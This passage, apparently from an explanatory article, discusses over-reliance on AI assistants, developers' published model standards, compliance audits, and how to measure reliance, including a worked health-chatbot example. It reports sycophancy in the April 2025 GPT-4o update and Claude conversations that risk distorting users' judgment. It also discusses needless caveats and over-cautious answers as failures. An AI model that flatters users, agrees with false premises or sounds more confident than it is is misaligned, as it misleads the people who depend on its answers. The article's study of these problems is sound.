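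The experiment also studied a different harm from that of following bad advice. The researchers had checked that the assistant's answers were correct, so asking for them was a problem only because people were there to practise. A health or shopping chatbot could tell users that they had accepted its last ten suggestions without opening a source. But that message wouldn't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, so it might just make users more suspicious of all of them.

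### What developers want their models to do

A model that gives fewer misleading answers protects people whether or not they notice how much they rely on it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), includes a commitment that people using ChatGPT should have easy access to trustworthy information that matters for safety. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later changes, most recently in August 2026.

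Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be open about uncertainty. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to sound more or less confident than it is. They also count unnecessary caveats and warnings, and vague answers given out of needless caution, as failures. OpenAI's Model Spec lists "Express uncertainty" as part of being honest, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

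Both documents also reject sycophancy. The August update clarified how OpenAI's models should handle questions based on false or unsupported premises. This matters because a user who starts from a mistaken belief may not notice when the model answers as if it were true.

Askell and colleagues differ more from OpenAI on reliance. They want Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This standard suits people who don't notice their reliance, because it depends on what they would think if they considered it. But Claude has to guess what they would think, often from a few messages. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the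 assistant.

These passages on reliance mostly concern dependence, not the mistake of accepting a wrong answer. A person could be happy, on reflection, to ask a chatbot about a rash and still follow bad advice. The companies' instructions to their models about honesty and uncertainty are more relevant to that mistake.

### Do the models comply?

A model may not meet its developer's published standard, and OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their developers' published standards, uses this episode to argue for independent checks. In the audit, one model writes test prompts, another answers them, and a third judges the answers. The main analysis uses the developer's model as the judge, so the judge and the model being tested could make the same errors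 in interpreting the rules.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results on 596 short test conversations. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Spec after training the older models. The conversations cover 225 separate points, with fewer than three conversations per point on average, so they show only roughly how well a model follows any one rule, such as the rule about uncertainty. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers using guidelines that people had checked. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

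GovAI recommends that developers publish results for each behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they have not tested it, and report how well models comply after release. Separate results would show more than a single overall score. But even perfect compliance wouldn't show that people rely on the answers appropriately, because users can still follow an answer that honestly expresses doubt, as they usually did in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

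### Testing with real users

Developers have to test a model with people to find out how people respond to it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring over-reliance should become central to developing and deploying LLMs, and propose three changes to how researchers measure it.

They want researchers to measure more than whether people accept an answer. For writing and code, researchers could measure how much of the LLM's text remains in the final version, from single sentences up to the whole document. For longer conversations, they could track whether an early suggestion shapes later decisions. These measures capture the partial adoption that a table with four outcomes leaves out. But they don't show whether the reliance was wise, because copying a perfect answer word for word gets the same score as copying a terrible one.

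Ibrahim and colleagues also want to judge reliance by what happens to the user. If someone relies on an LLM and doesn't achieve what they wanted, that counts as over-reliance. Judging by outcome lets researchers study questions with no answer key, though they might have to wait days or weeks for the outcome of career advice, for example. Fok and Weld's objection to grading by outcome applies here too, since a job applicant can follow excellent advice and still not get the job. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use the tool or not and comparing the two groups, because luck should affect both equally.

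Finally, they recommend recording people's confidence and signs of checking, such as opening sources and asking follow-up questions. In controlled studies with planted errors, researchers could plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right. Follow-up questions need careful interpretation, though, because Liu and colleagues found that people who over-relied asked them too.

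A developer could use these measures to build a test that a product must pass before release, though Ibrahim and colleagues don't set a passing score. The test would need typical users, not just the company's staff, and a realistic mix of right and wrong answers. It should also count how often people reject good advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept that evidence of harm outside the laboratory is still limited and often consists of isolated cases. They used three LLMs to look for over-reliance in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The number of such cases has grown as AI has spread. But people can only report incidents that somebody noticed, so the database can't show how common unnoticed over-reliance is.

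### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Asking users whether they liked an answer is easier than finding out whether it helped them. But users often can't tell whether an answer helped, as Bo and Kazemitabaar found with their sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Developers who train a model on such ratings may teach it to sound confident.

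This probably contributed to the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *SpecEval* reports that OpenAI attributed the rise in sycophancy to weighting different kinds of feedback incorrectly.

Anthropic has found a similar problem in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's view of reality, lead them to value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

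Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that chose between two versions of a model by user ratings could pick the one that puts people at greater risk. However, the study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and people may rate a conversation highly because it helped them in other ways. The people who rate conversations also may not be typical users.

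### Which error should a health chatbot guard against?

Suppose a health service offers a chatbot that advises people whether their symptoms need urgent care. Wrong reliance on it could lead someone who needs urgent care to stay at home, or someone who doesn't to make a needless visit. Either harm can come from over-reliance or under-reliance. For example, a person who needs urgent care is in danger if they follow wrong advice to wait or ignore correct advice to go now.

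In an invented example, 1,000 people plan to wait but a chatbot tells them to go, and another 1,000 plan to go but the chatbot tells them to wait. The chatbot is right 90% of the time in both groups. People follow 80% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong, and a warning to treat the advice with caution lowers that share to 70%.

| Where the warning appears | People who need urgent care but stay at home | Needless visits |
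|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 260 | 260 |
| On all advice | 340 | 340 |
| Only on "you can wait" | 250 | 350 |

Putting the warning on all advice makes both outcomes worse, because the chatbot is usually right. Putting it only on reassuring advice keeps 10 more people from dangerously staying at home but leads to 90 more needless visits. That is worthwhile if missing an urgent case is more than nine times as bad as a needless visit, which seems likely for chest pain but not for a mild sore throat. The health service therefore can't use a single setting for how cautious users should be, because it should mainly guard against over-reliance when the advice is reassuring and against under-reliance when the advice is to get help.

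None of this requires users to notice their own reliance. The service could also require the chatbot to ask about danger signs before it reassures anyone. This could prevent some errors in the advice itself, since Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out facts that an LLM needs. But Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made people accept more recommendations, including faulty ones, so the service would have to check that the advice improved enough to make up for this.

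A test before release could use actors' scripts or written cases with known answers, and include wrong advice in both directions. The main results would be the two columns of the table rather than users' ratings, because anxious people may well give the highest ratings to a chatbot that tells them not to worry. The service would also have to repeat the test when it changed the model, because the effect of a warning depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the chatbot in the example were right only half the time, putting the warning on all advice would no longer make either total worse.

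### Objections from people who rely on purpose

People sometimes hand over a task because they have better things to do, and a tool that keeps questioning this decision is paternalistic. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults, and they list lecturing, condescension and unnecessary clarifying questions among the failures to avoid. They also argue that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

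The objection is strongest against tools that act on a guess about what users are thinking. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph may have read it carefully, or may not mind a mistake in a holiday plan. Feedback is easier to defend because it describes what people did and leaves every option open, but it is not entirely neutral. A note that the assistant did most of the work can feel like criticism, and some of Maier and colleagues' participants may have asked for fewer answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

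Protections can also demand extra effort from users, but the feedback doesn't seem to have done so. During practice, people who got it rated their mental effort at 7.2 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.6 for people who had only the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. The reward group's average was 7.8, significantly higher than the feedback group's. But the experiment lasted one session, and people who saw such notes every day might find them tiresome or stop reading them.

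Discouraging AI use may also deprive people of good help. The reward scheme led participants to ask for any help on about a quarter fewer problems than people who had only the assistant, but they did no better on the test. Reducing AI use is therefore a poor goal in itself.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have optional learning modes that guide students towards an answer. Making these modes optional avoids paternalism, but the students who most need them may not think to switch them on. Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants give feedback by default, which they consider reasonable because it doesn't withhold answers. People who rely on the tool deliberately could then turn the feedback off, and those who hadn't noticed how much they rely on it would see the feedback at least once.
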